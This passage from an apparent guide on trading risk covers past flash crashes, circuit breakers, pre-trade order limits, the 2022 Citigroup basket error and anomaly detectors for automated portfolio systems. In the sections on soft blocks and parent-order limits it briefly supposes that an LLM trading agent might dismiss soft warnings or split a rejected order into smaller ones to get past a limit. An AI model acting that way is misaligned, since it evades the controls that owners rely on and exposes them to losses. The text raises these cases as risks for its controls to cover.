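| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop |

The E-mini lost over 5% in the four and a half minutes before the pause. Arbitrageurs spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap futures and selling stocks and index funds against them. Stock prices were at their worst after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from retail stop-loss orders, which become market orders once triggered. With almost no buyers left, these orders filled at whatever price was available.

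The fund's algorithm had sold less than half of its contracts by the time of the pause, and it was still running. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the firm under investigation kept selling until 2:51. The algorithm therefore sold the remaining 40,000 contracts in the last six minutes, while the price was rising.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had the exchange's own record of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with account identifiers. That let them study over 15,000 accounts, where most research on fast traders has to guess who is who or covers a single stock exchange. They looked for intermediaries, meaning traders who buy from people in a hurry to sell and pass the contracts on soon afterward. To count as one, an account had to meet three conditions:

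- It traded at least ten contracts on at least one of the three days before the crash.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
- Its position from minute to minute typically strayed from that closing position by no more than 0.5% of its daily volume.

The sixteen most active of these accounts were classified as "High Frequency Traders" and the rest, around 190 on a typical day, as "Market Makers". The classification did not use behavior on 6 May, the day of the crash, so a High Frequency Trader that did something unusual that day stayed in the group. High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of volume on the days before the crash and 29% on 6 May.

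The fast traders and market makers could not have absorbed the fund's order. Together, the fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted. Arbitrageurs and other opportunistic traders bought most of the difference, but only while they could sell stocks to offset their purchases.

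Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in each group's holdings with price changes, second by second. Traditional market makers buy when the price falls and sell when it rises, which steadies it. The fast traders instead bought in the same seconds that the price rose and sold in the same seconds that it fell. When they were net buyers in one second, the price tended to rise in the next and stay higher for at least twenty seconds. One explanation is that they spot a change first and trade against offers that slower traders haven't updated yet.

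During the crash the market makers' pattern changed, but the fast traders' pattern did not. That consistency does not show that the fast traders were harmless. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively, and the price fell further as they sold. They routinely sell quickly to get back to a small position, which is normally harmless, but on 6 May they did it in a market that had run out of buyers. A monitor that compared these programs only with their own past behavior would probably have detected nothing wrong.

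The published paper is also milder about fast traders than its drafts were. In May 2011, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that fast traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. In their May 2014 draft, they said fast traders had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the 2017 abstract, they say only that fast traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. They also point out that their regression shows how holdings and prices moved together but can't show which caused which. Their data don't include unfilled orders, so they can't measure how many offers the fast traders withdrew.

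### The dispute over the cause

CME, which runs the futures exchange, defended the fund's order as legitimate hedging. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and under 9% of the volume while the program was running. Both percentages are correct, but rapid reselling inflated the total volume, while the fund's sales were a lasting change in its position. A better indication of the order's size is that no trader had changed its net position by as much in a single day that year.

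It is less clear whether the algorithm itself pushed the price down. The data company Nanex argued that the algorithm never sent orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the seller's trades, found that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which do trade immediately. They also argue that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest S&P 500 fund may have broken during the crash. That would explain a sudden fall better than the size of the order alone, because arbitrageurs were the only group buying enough to keep up with the sellers.

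In 2015 US prosecutors named another suspect in the crash, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home near London. They charged him with spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, to make other traders think there were more sellers than there were. On 6 May 2010 his fake orders at times made up more than a fifth of the sell side of the E-mini order book. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but not to causing the crash. His program stopped at about 2:40, before the steepest fall began.

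Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined the whole order book, including orders that never traded. They judged it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash and found the regulators' account consistent with the data. That account seems the best reading of the evidence so far. A large sell program began in a volatile market, and its design made it sell faster as conditions worsened. Spoofing may have reduced liquidity beforehand, but no study has shown that it was necessary for the crash.

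### Three later crashes

On 15 October 2014 the prices of US government bonds, called Treasuries, shot up. Treasuries are usually quoted by their yield, the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, which falls when the price rises. Between 9:33 and 9:39 that morning the ten-year yield dropped from 2.02% to 1.86%, and over the next five minutes it went back to 1.99%. This means the price rose by roughly 1.4% and then lost almost all of that gain. The U.S. Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015) calls the Treasury market the deepest and most liquid government bond market in the world.

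Investigators found no trigger for the price jump. After weak retail sales figures came out at 8:30, the yield fell by eleven basis points within 25 minutes, although past reactions suggested a fall of about two. Nothing else was announced before 9:33. The large trades in that hour were not unusual in size, and the main groups of traders hardly changed their net positions while the price was jumping.

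The order book did change. The amount available to trade fell to about 20% of normal, even as volume rose to between six and ten times its average. Over half of the trading came from principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer. These firms kept their spreads narrow but offered to trade much less at those prices. They also started most of the trades that pushed the price further in the direction it was moving. Banks instead widened their spreads and for a while made almost no offers to sell. A monitor that tracked only spreads or only volume would have been misleading, because spreads stayed narrow at some firms and volume was high across the market.

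The sterling crash was far quicker. *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), prepared for central banks at the Bank for International Settlements, gives a second-by-second account. Just after midnight in London, traders sold about £252 million on the Reuters platform within eight seconds, and the pound slipped from $1.2600 to $1.2494. Trading was orderly up to that point, and the spread barely moved. At 00:07:15 the fall triggered an automatic ten-second pause on the futures exchange, and spreads in the currency market widened sharply. By 00:07:34 sellers had used up every bid on several platforms. The lowest trade on Reuters, at $1.1491, came seven seconds later.

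*The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, 2018) puts the pound's fall at nearly 10%. Published figures differ slightly, and currency traders have no agreed method for determining the low. The trigger is also uncertain. BIS points to stop-loss orders and to banks that had sold options on the pound and had to sell more pounds as it fell. A news story about Brexit appeared ten seconds after the fall began, so the story can't have been the trigger.

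People contributed to this crash as much as software did. FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* blames investment banks and other dealers for leaving the market and amplifying the fall. *Market Functioning*, a Bank of England speech (Salmon, 2017), says that both human and automated traders withdrew. The staff on duty in Asia had less experience with sterling, lower risk limits and less knowledge of which algorithms suited such conditions than their colleagues in London. Anyone who plans to have an overnight deputy answer alerts would need to fix the same weakness.

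The crypto crash of Friday, 10 October 2025 had an obvious trigger. Shortly before 5 p.m. in New York, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded near $122,000 that morning, fell below $105,000, and the steepest part of the drop took about half an hour. The data firm CoinGlass counted about $19 billion in liquidations over 24 hours, affecting 1.6 million traders.

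Liquidation spreads losses from one account to the next because each forced sale lowers the price and uses up the capital behind other positions. If they can't sell at a price that covers the loss, many exchanges turn to auto-deleveraging, which forcibly closes winning positions on the other side. A trader who owned coins and had bet on a fall to protect them could lose that protection in the middle of the crash.

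On Binance, the largest exchange, the token USDe traded at around $0.65 while elsewhere it stayed close to its intended value of $1. Traders who used it as collateral lost positions because of a price found on one exchange, and Binance later paid compensation. The drop was closer to a faulty price feed than to a market anomaly, though those traders' systems would have registered it as an anomaly.

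| Event | Size of move | Duration | Trigger | Part automation played | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stock futures, 6 May 2010 | Down over 5% | 4.5 minutes; recovery by 3:08 | $4.1 billion sell program in a falling market | Volume-based selling; fast traders resold what they bought | Five-second pause, then buyers returned |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | Up about 1.4% in price | 6 minutes up, 5 back | None found | Trading firms offered less and traded with the move | Reversed without a halt on the bond platforms |
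| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Down almost 9% | 38 seconds; mostly reversed within 10 minutes | Heavy selling at a quiet hour; origin unknown | Stop-loss orders and withdrawal of automated quotes | Bids returned while futures trading stopped and started |
| Bitcoin, 10 October 2025 | Down about 14% | About half an hour at its steepest | Tariff announcement | Exchanges' software sold positions as collateral ran out | Buyers returned after the liquidations; no market-wide halt |

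The evidence is much better for the first three rows than for the last. Regulators or central banks could examine order-level data for the earlier crashes, while accounts of October 2025 come mostly from exchanges and data firms, some of which had reasons to blame each other.

No official finding appears to implicate AI agents in a market crash as of 2026. This is weak evidence that they are safe, because retail agents are only months old and control mostly small accounts. Official findings also take time, and the reports on the three earlier crashes took about five, nine and three months.

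### Fast traders and liquidity

On ordinary days, automated trading has made trading cheaper. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) tested this using a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange. The exchange began publishing new quotes automatically, which helped algorithms far more than people. It did this for some stocks before others, so comparing stocks with and without automatic quotes separated the effect of algorithms from market-wide changes. More algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly in large stocks.

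In the opening example, each cent off the spread saves the system $10 on its purchase of 2,000 shares. But Hendershott and colleagues studied a period of mostly rising prices and left open whether the benefit would persist in a turbulent market.

In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, Brogaard and colleagues (2018) used Nasdaq data that identify fast traders to study the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price moves. When a single stock jumped or plunged, fast traders on average took the other side of slower traders' orders. They did so even when the price change was permanent, which means they often lost money on the trade. The study found little evidence that fast traders caused these moves.

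When several stocks made extreme moves at once, the fast traders demanded more liquidity than they supplied. A firm that trades hundreds of stocks can afford a loss in one of them, but not the same loss in all of them at once. This fits 2010, because trading an E-mini is in effect trading 500 stocks at once. It also resembles August 2007, when many quantitative funds lost money together.

U.S. Treasury staff raised the same possibility about bonds, where spreads were at historic lows but better average liquidity might come with rare, severe failures. Four crashes are too few to settle that question, and markets also crashed when people did all the trading. But for someone who sets up an autonomous portfolio system, average liquidity is a poor guide to an emergency. A cost model fitted to normal days will assume there are buyers, and there may not be enough of them when the system tries to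 sell the whole portfolio.

### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breakers halt or slow trading after a large price move. Their triggers and durations vary greatly.

The 2010 pause in E-mini futures was one of the shortest trading pauses. CME's software checked whether a chain of stop orders was about to push the price more than six index points, then about half a percent, beyond the last price. If so, it stopped all trades for five seconds before the orders could move the price that far. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then found a single price at which to restart.

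US stocks now have two further layers of protection. The first stops all US stock trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops for another fifteen minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The fifteen-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. The second layer keeps each stock within a band around its average price over the last five minutes, normally 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

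These bands wouldn't have helped in the opening example, in which a stock fell from $50 to $47 in four minutes. If trading was evenly spread over that time, the five-minute average had fallen to around $49 by the end, which put the lower limit at about $46.50. The owner's monitor raised its alarm while the price was still within the exchange's limits, so a system can't rely on the exchange to decide when it should stop.

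### Whether halts help

In 2010, prices began to recover as soon as the five-second pause ended, and regulators credited the pause. Five seconds was too short for most people to act, but long enough for software to send new buy orders and for a few traders to notice that futures had become cheap. But one recovery is weak evidence, and the Treasury move of 2014 reversed just as fast on bond platforms that had no circuit breakers.

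The trading halt during sterling's 2016 crash may have done harm. The futures exchange handled only about 5 to 10% of trading in sterling, so its pause didn't stop the selling elsewhere. But it cut off prices that many dealers' software relied on, and some dealers stopped quoting. BIS says the pause's effect can't be separated from that of the price fall just before it. The contrast with 2010 is still plausible, because the 2010 pause covered the market that was leading the fall, while in 2016 most traders could carry on without the futures exchange.

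The US rule that halts trading across the whole market had its first real tests in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, when it was triggered on four days. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading and done no harm. But the group's members had helped to design the rule, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without it.

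Critics of circuit breakers worry most that traders will rush to sell before a halt. A trader who expects trading to stop when the market falls 7% has a reason to sell at 6%, while it is still possible, and if enough traders do so, they trigger the halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold, and having a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach it.

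In January 2016, a new rule in China stopped trading for fifteen minutes after the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. On the rule's fourth day of operation, the market fell 5%, paused, reopened, and reached 7% within about two minutes. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had a strong reason to do so before the market closed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

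The US working group found no significant magnet effect in March 2020. Both results can be true, because the first US threshold is further from a normal day's movement than China's was, and the next is six percentage points beyond it. The objection is strongest against thresholds that are close to normal daily movements and to each other.

Single-stock pauses can also cause automated systems to use outdated prices. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading more than 1,200 times in 471 stocks and funds, mostly in the first hours of the day. Index funds were affected most. A fund's price should match the value of its stocks, but some of those stocks weren't trading either, so the firms that normally keep the two in line lacked the current prices they needed to compare them. A portfolio system that keeps running in such a market may calculate its weights from prices several minutes old.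 It needs to detect paused stocks and leave them out of new orders.

### How much time a person had

The table shows the time from the start of the steep move to its most extreme price. A person would have that long to respond if the monitor raised an alarm immediately, but a real alarm would probably come later.

| Event | Time available | Could a person do anything useful? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2010 | About 4.5 minutes, or 13 from the fund's first order | Yes. The fund could pause its algorithm, and other investors could cancel stop-loss orders |
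| 15 October 2014 | Just over 6 minutes | Yes, if already at a desk. Some traders switched off automated quoting and dealt by hand |
| 7 October 2016 | 38 seconds | No. Only rules set in advance could act; a person could review the trades afterward |
| 10 October 2025 | About half an hour | Yes, with spare cash and a working connection. A trader could add collateral or cut positions |

Suppose a person needs one minute to pick up the phone and open the account, and two more to check a second price source and compare the system's holdings with the broker's. They would have had about a minute and a half left in 2010 and a little over three minutes in 2014. In 2016, the price would have hit its low more than two minutes earlier. Someone asleep would have missed the 2010 and 2014 events entirely, and would have had to wake up quickly to catch the one in 2025.

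In 2010, the person at the fund had the best chance of helping, because the fund's algorithm was contributing to the crash and its owner could have stopped it. An alert based on price alone would have come at about 2:41 p.m., nine minutes after the program started. An alert based on the program's selling speed could have come much earlier, since it was selling about five times as fast as it would have on a normal day. Most owners of automated systems trade too little to affect a crash and can only decide what to do with their own accounts.

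Acting quickly can also be worse than doing nothing. One to two minutes after the pound began to fall, it traded at $1.20 to $1.22. By 00:20 it had settled at around $1.23, about 2.2% below its starting level. An owner who sold at $1.21 in response to an alert would have received nearly 2% less than one who sold ten minutes later. Some trades made near the low were later canceled or repriced, but this depended on private agreements that a retail customer may not have.

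For an account without leverage, the safest default for an unanswered alert in these four events was to stop sending new orders, cancel any stop-loss orders that would sell at any price, and keep existing holdings. That default would do badly in a fall that doesn't reverse, such as one caused by real news about a company. It is meant for the first few minutes, when nobody knows whether the fall will reverse.

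A trader using leverage can't rely on waiting for prices to recover. With leverage of ten, Bitcoin's 14% drop wiped out the capital behind a position well before the low, regardless of the trader's plans. With leverage of three, the same drop cost 42% of the capital and left the position open. Traders had to choose their leverage before the announcement, when the market was calm and higher leverage seemed manageable.

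## Setting limits that stop orders without a human

In May 2021 an order system at Citigroup's London securities business began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had stopped the orders by 14:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks and the largest investment firms. At 600 orders a second, a system would send 108,000 orders in the three minutes a person might need to open an account and check it.

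Nobody at Citigroup got an alert, either. Four months earlier, the bank had switched off a check that another of its systems already performed, and a bug switched off three more, including the one that blocks duplicate orders. Switching off those checks also turned off the alerts they produced.

Errors this fast need limits that act on their own, and so do slower ones whose orders would fill before anyone answers an alert.

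### The checks in order

Suppose the $10 million system from the opening example usually trades about $100,000 of a stock at a time, in ten child orders of $10,000 each. Its limits might look like this.

| Control | What it does | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Rejects an order priced too far from a reference price | 3% from the latest trade |
| Maximum value | Rejects an order worth too much money | $20,000 per child order |
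| Maximum volume | Rejects an order for too many shares | 400 shares of a $50 stock |
| Message limit | Caps new orders, changes and cancellations | 30 a minute |
| Repeated-execution throttle | Disables a strategy that has repeated itself too often, until a person re-enables it | 15 child orders per parent order |
| Position and loss limits | Block orders that would make a holding too large, or that follow a large loss | 4% of the account per stock; 2% loss in a day |
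| Kill function | Cancels all open orders at once | A button, plus an automatic trigger |

EU rules require the first five controls for every instrument a firm trades by algorithm. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, says a firm may leave one out if it doesn't apply or if another control already does its job, but must justify this in writing. ESMA also expects firms not to rely solely on the exchange's own checks.

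A price collar depends on its reference price. When the stock in the opening example falls from $50 to $47, a 3% collar around the current price accepts a sale at $46.80. If the data feed has frozen at $50, the same collar rejects every price below $48.50, so the system can't sell. A market order has no price to check, so the system should send limit orders.

Value and volume limits overlap, but they fail in different ways. If the feed wrongly shows the $50 stock at $5, a $200,000 order for 4,000 shares appears to be worth $20,000 and passes the value limit. The 400-share limit still stops the order because it doesn't depend on price.

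At Citigroup's 600 orders a second, a limit of 30 messages a minute would have taken effect within a twentieth of a second. A system that repeats the same purchase every two minutes would never reach that limit, but the throttle would catch it after half an hour.

The kill function should run outside the trading software, because that software may have failed. ESMA expects a firm that uses a supplier's algorithm to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. A retail customer whose agent runs on a laptop needs a similar kill function at the broker, because orders that have reached the broker stay open when the laptop crashes.

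### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block rejects an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block holds the order and warns the trader, who can still send it. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory for firms that trade by algorithm and strongly recommends soft ones. Soft blocks use the same measures with lower thresholds, so if the hard limit on a child order is $20,000, the soft one might be $15,000.

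A limit is hard only if traders and trading desks can't override it. A desk whose order is blocked wants the trade to go through and is probably in a hurry. ESMA therefore expects trading, risk management and compliance staff to set hard limits together and document how they did it. Traders shouldn't be able to lift a hard limit, even with someone else's consent, until the firm has thoroughly reviewed the limit's settings. They also shouldn't be able to get around it by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

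Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in an automated quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021. Bank policy required approval for each change, and the PRA found that the traders didn't know this. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so most probably did little harm, but traders could change a supposedly hard limit without approval.

Soft blocks have a different weakness. Someone who clicks "OK" out of habit all day will eventually click it on the wrong order. ESMA recommends that an override require active input, such as re-entering the order's details. It also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the staff who monitor trading.

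Soft and hard blocks were both designed for human traders. In an autonomous portfolio system, software sends the orders, and an LLM agent that can read a soft warning may also be able to dismiss it. A person should therefore decide whether to override a soft block, and the order should wait for that decision. If nobody is available, the soft block can serve only as an early alert, and the hard block has to stop the order.

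ESMA expects firms to set their limits from data, considering each instrument's price, liquidity and volatility, their own risk tolerance, and the signals that drive the trading, including those from AI models. An owner could start by recording the size of every parent order for a few months. The soft limit would go above nearly all of them and the hard limit above the largest order the strategy could legitimately need. ESMA also wants firms to count how often each limit triggers, since people will learn to ignore a soft block that triggers every day and a limit that never triggers may be too loose to help.

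### Limits on parent orders

Suppose a data error makes a system try to sell $50 million of a stock instead of $500,000. The execution algorithm splits the order into fifty child orders of $1 million each. If the only limit is $1 million per child order, all fifty pass.

A $2 million limit on the parent order would reject it before the slicing starts. A cumulative limit, which adds up the child orders, would let two through and block the third, so $48 million would never reach the market. ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total, because each check catches errors that the others miss.

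| Error | $1 million child limit | $2 million parent limit | $2 million cumulative limit per stock per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $50 million parent order | Passes all fifty slices | Blocks it at the start | Blocks it after $2 million |
| A correct $500,000 parent order that the software keeps resending in slices | Passes every slice | Passes | Blocks it after $2 million |
| Fifty separate parent orders of $1 million | Passes all fifty | Passes all fifty | Blocks them after $2 million |

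The running total that ESMA describes compares the child orders with the size of their parent. That would stop the loop in the second row even earlier, at $500,000, but it would miss the fifty separate orders because each one matches its parent exactly. An LLM agent could easily send separate orders like these if it responds to a rejected order by trying several smaller ones, so the limit should also cover everything the account trades in that stock.

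The system has to count orders toward its limit when it sends them. It can send fifty orders before the exchange reports the first completed trade, and until then a count based only on completed trades stays at zero.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system and entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. That meant 58 million units of a share index priced at almost $7,700 each. The resulting basket was worth $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

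The trader checked the total, but the price feed for that field was down, so the software used a price of −1 and showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once without reading the whole list. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and showed no figure because of the missing price data. A final box then showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

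| What happened to the basket | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

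The controls kept $255 billion from reaching the execution algorithm, as the FCA notes, and later suspended most of the rest. Citigroup still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. The hard block on value applied to each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion per stock, and no hard block covered the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used a whole-basket block since 2013, and the FCA concludes that it would have prevented the incident.

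Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. A Citigroup desk raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. The threshold was still 15% on 2 May, when the control suspended eight orders.

The execution algorithm limited the damage, although that wasn't its purpose. It spread the sales over the day in line with normal trading volume, so it had sold only a small part of the basket when the trader cancelled the order. A faster algorithm could have caused far larger losses in the same fourteen minutes.

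The staff monitoring the orders didn't catch the mistake. The usual monitoring desk was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. Within six seconds of the orders arriving, the second desk received 284 on-screen alerts, each for an order above $25 million, and didn't pass them on. When the market fell, the desk's staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team sent an email at 9:31, twenty minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later.

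The trader found the error almost by accident at 9:07, while checking the bank's risk system to make sure a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. They expected a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if shares rose, but saw a fast-growing one of $800 million that would gain if shares fell. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. Stockholm's main index fell by 8% at one point before recovering most of the loss. Turnover on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges reached €378 million in eight minutes, about five times the average, according to BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. The FCA says only that the sales coincided with the falls, but Nasdaq blamed one participant's selling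 for the drop in Stockholm. Nasdaq saw no reason to cancel any trades.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine also covered failures going back to 2018. A week later the German regulator, BaFin, fined the group's European company €12,975,000. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024) says the company had no effective systems to keep its trading within appropriate limits.

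Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had cut the hard limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price control to 5% and added a $4 billion hard limit on the whole basket. The basket limit still looks loose, because it would have allowed a basket sixty times too large, worth $3.5 billion, which is more than twice what Citigroup actually sold. The desk handles client trades of over $1 billion, so a much lower fixed limit might block normal business. For a hedge, a limit tied to the size of the position being hedged would be tighter without causing that problem.

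Requiring active input might not have helped much either, because a trader asked to retype the quantity would probably have typed 58 million again. A check that compared the basket's value with a dollar total entered by the trader would have exposed the mistake.

### What tight limits cost

Order limits can block large orders that are correct. The $100 million portfolio of a stock fund and a bond fund normally needs only small trades, so its owner might cap each order at $5 million. When volatility doubles, the system has to sell $47 million to reduce risk, and the cap blocks the sale. An owner who bases limits on a few quiet months will have this problem in the first volatile week. ESMA expects firms to have a written procedure for orders they still want to send after a block, and an owner should decide in advance who can release such a sale.

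A limit can also leave a hedge half finished. In May 2018 a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each was larger than its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff split the purchase in two and got 2 million shares into the closing auction, but didn't notice in time that the sale had also been rejected. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

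The exchange's limit worked as intended. Citigroup lost money because its systems treated the two orders as unrelated. If a strategy depends on two orders going through together, blocking one should also hold the other.

In November 2020 a software update at Citigroup subjected the bank's own hedges to price limits meant for clients' orders. A trader hedging a $12.5 million basket noticed only because the orders were filling slowly. The loss was minor, but the bank carried unwanted risk while it waited for them to fill.

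People also respond to tight limits by loosening them. Citigroup had good reason to raise its price control to 15% in March 2020, because a 5% move in that market no longer meant something was wrong, but it was a mistake to leave the control at that level. A temporary increase should have an end date, after which the software restores the old limit unless someone renews the increase.

### Orders that reduce risk

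Loss and position limits should block only orders that add risk. If a loss limit stops all orders once an account is down 2%, the system can't sell the stock that caused the loss. If the account is leveraged, the broker may then liquidate the position itself.

The software needs an exact test for whether an order reduces risk. For a single holding, an order passes if it moves the position toward zero without going past it. An account with 5,400 shares can sell up to 5,400. Selling 6,000 would leave it 600 shares short, meaning it owes shares it doesn't have and loses money if the price rises. The test also has to count open orders. If the software checks two 5,400-share sell orders separately, both pass, but filling both would leave the account 5,400 shares short.

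Deciding which orders to stop is harder when holdings offset one another. If an account owns $1 million of stocks and has sold $1 million of index futures to protect them, selling the stocks leaves it with only a bet that the market will fall. The system therefore has to recalculate the risk of the whole portfolio, which takes longer and depends on risk estimates that may be wrong.

The other checks should stay on. Citigroup's order was a sale meant to reduce risk, so an exemption for anything labelled a hedge would have let the entire $444 billion through. Limits on messages and total size are as necessary for closing a position as for opening one. The price collar may need to be wider for closing orders, since spreads and price moves are larger in a crisis, but removing it would let the system sell at any price.

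### Stopping, cancelling or selling

When a limit shows that something is seriously wrong, the system can do three things, and they differ greatly in cost.

| Response | What it prevents | What remains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop new orders | Any further decisions by the system | Open orders and all holdings | Open orders can still fill |
| Cancel open orders | Trades from orders that haven't filled yet | All holdings | It can remove protective stop orders or leave one side of a pair |
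| Sell everything | Further losses on the holdings, once they are sold | Cash | A high cost, and sales based on bad data |

Stopping the system comes before cancelling its orders, because a running system may replace the cancelled orders. Stopping is also easy to reverse, so it suits automatic triggers that will sometimes be wrong. ESMA describes responses that pause one algorithm in one instrument or one market before the firm resorts to the kill function, so that a fault in one stock doesn't stop trading in the others.

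Cancelling open orders makes sense when the orders themselves may be wrong, as at Citigroup. An order can still fill while its cancellation is on the way, so the software should wait for the broker to confirm each cancellation. Stop orders that protect a leveraged position need a separate decision, because cancelling them with the rest can leave the position exposed.

Selling everything is rarely a good automatic response. If spreads on all fifty stocks widened in the same proportion as the one in the opening example, selling the $10 million account would cost about $43,000, even if every order filled at the bid. If the trigger was a faulty price feed, the owner would pay that needlessly. The sale would also have to rely on the same software and data that had just failed.

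Leverage is the main exception, because the broker may sell if the owner doesn't. Even then, the system can usually sell only part of the position. If a trader uses $10,000 of capital to hold $30,000 of stock and the stock falls 6%, the trader has $8,200 of capital and $28,200 of stock, so leverage has risen from 3 to about 3.4. Selling $3,600 of the stock brings leverage back to 3, and a person can decide what to do with the rest.

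## Detecting anomalies and choosing the alarm threshold

Hard limits block only the actions that the people who set them thought to forbid. A stock falling 6% in four minutes doesn't break an order limit, and neither does an agent buying small amounts of the wrong company's shares. Alarms are for cases like these, where something looks wrong and a person has to decide what to do.

### What to monitor

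An owner can monitor the market, the data feed, the system's own orders and positions, and the monitor itself.

| Area | One signal | Another signal |
|---|---|---|
| Market | A price move far larger than recent volatility implies | A spread several times its usual width for that time of day |
| Data feed | No new price for a stock that normally trades every few seconds | A gap between two independent price sources |
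| Orders and positions | Holdings that differ from the broker's records | A parent order that is filling much faster than planned |
| Monitor | A missing heartbeat, the short message it should send every minute | A fake anomaly, planted each morning, that raises no alarm |

An alert that includes readings such as a second source's price and the broker's record of holdings saves the person from looking them up while the price is moving.

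The monitor itself is the easiest thing to forget to check, because when it crashes it sends no alarms, just as on a quiet day. It has to send regular messages, called a heartbeat, to a separate service on another machine, which alerts the owner when the messages stop. A heartbeat shows only that the program is running. Feeding the monitor a fake 10% fall in an invented stock also tests whether it detects the fall and whether the alert reaches the owner's phone.

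### How the detectors work

The simplest detector divides each return by recent volatility:

zₜ = rₜ / σₜ

Here rₜ is the return over the latest minute and σₜ is the volatility of one-minute returns, estimated from earlier minutes. A common estimate gives the most recent minutes the most weight:

σₜ² = 0.94 σₜ₋₁² + 0.06 rₜ₋₁²

Suppose the volatility estimate σ is 0.1% and the price falls 1% in a minute. The score is −10, which would trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold. But the fall then raises σ to 0.26%, so a second 1% fall scores only −3.8 and doesn't trigger an alarm at a threshold of five. The software should therefore keep an alarm active until someone clears it, even if scores return to normal.

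A scaled return catches sudden moves but is slow to catch a small change that persists. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ − zₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h

To monitor a strategy's daily profit, CUSUM first calculates zₜ, the difference between the day's result and the expected result, divided by the standard deviation of daily results. It adds up the shortfalls in a running total, S, and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h, often set at 5. Each day it also subtracts an allowance, k, often 0.5, so that ordinary bad days don't add up. If a strategy breaks and its average result drops by one standard deviation, S rises by about 0.5 a day and the alarm comes after about ten trading days. A rule that triggers only when a single day's result is three standard deviations below expectations would take 44 days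 on average. CUSUM also raises fewer false alarms if results follow a normal distribution, about one every 940 trading days compared with one every 740 for the single-day rule.

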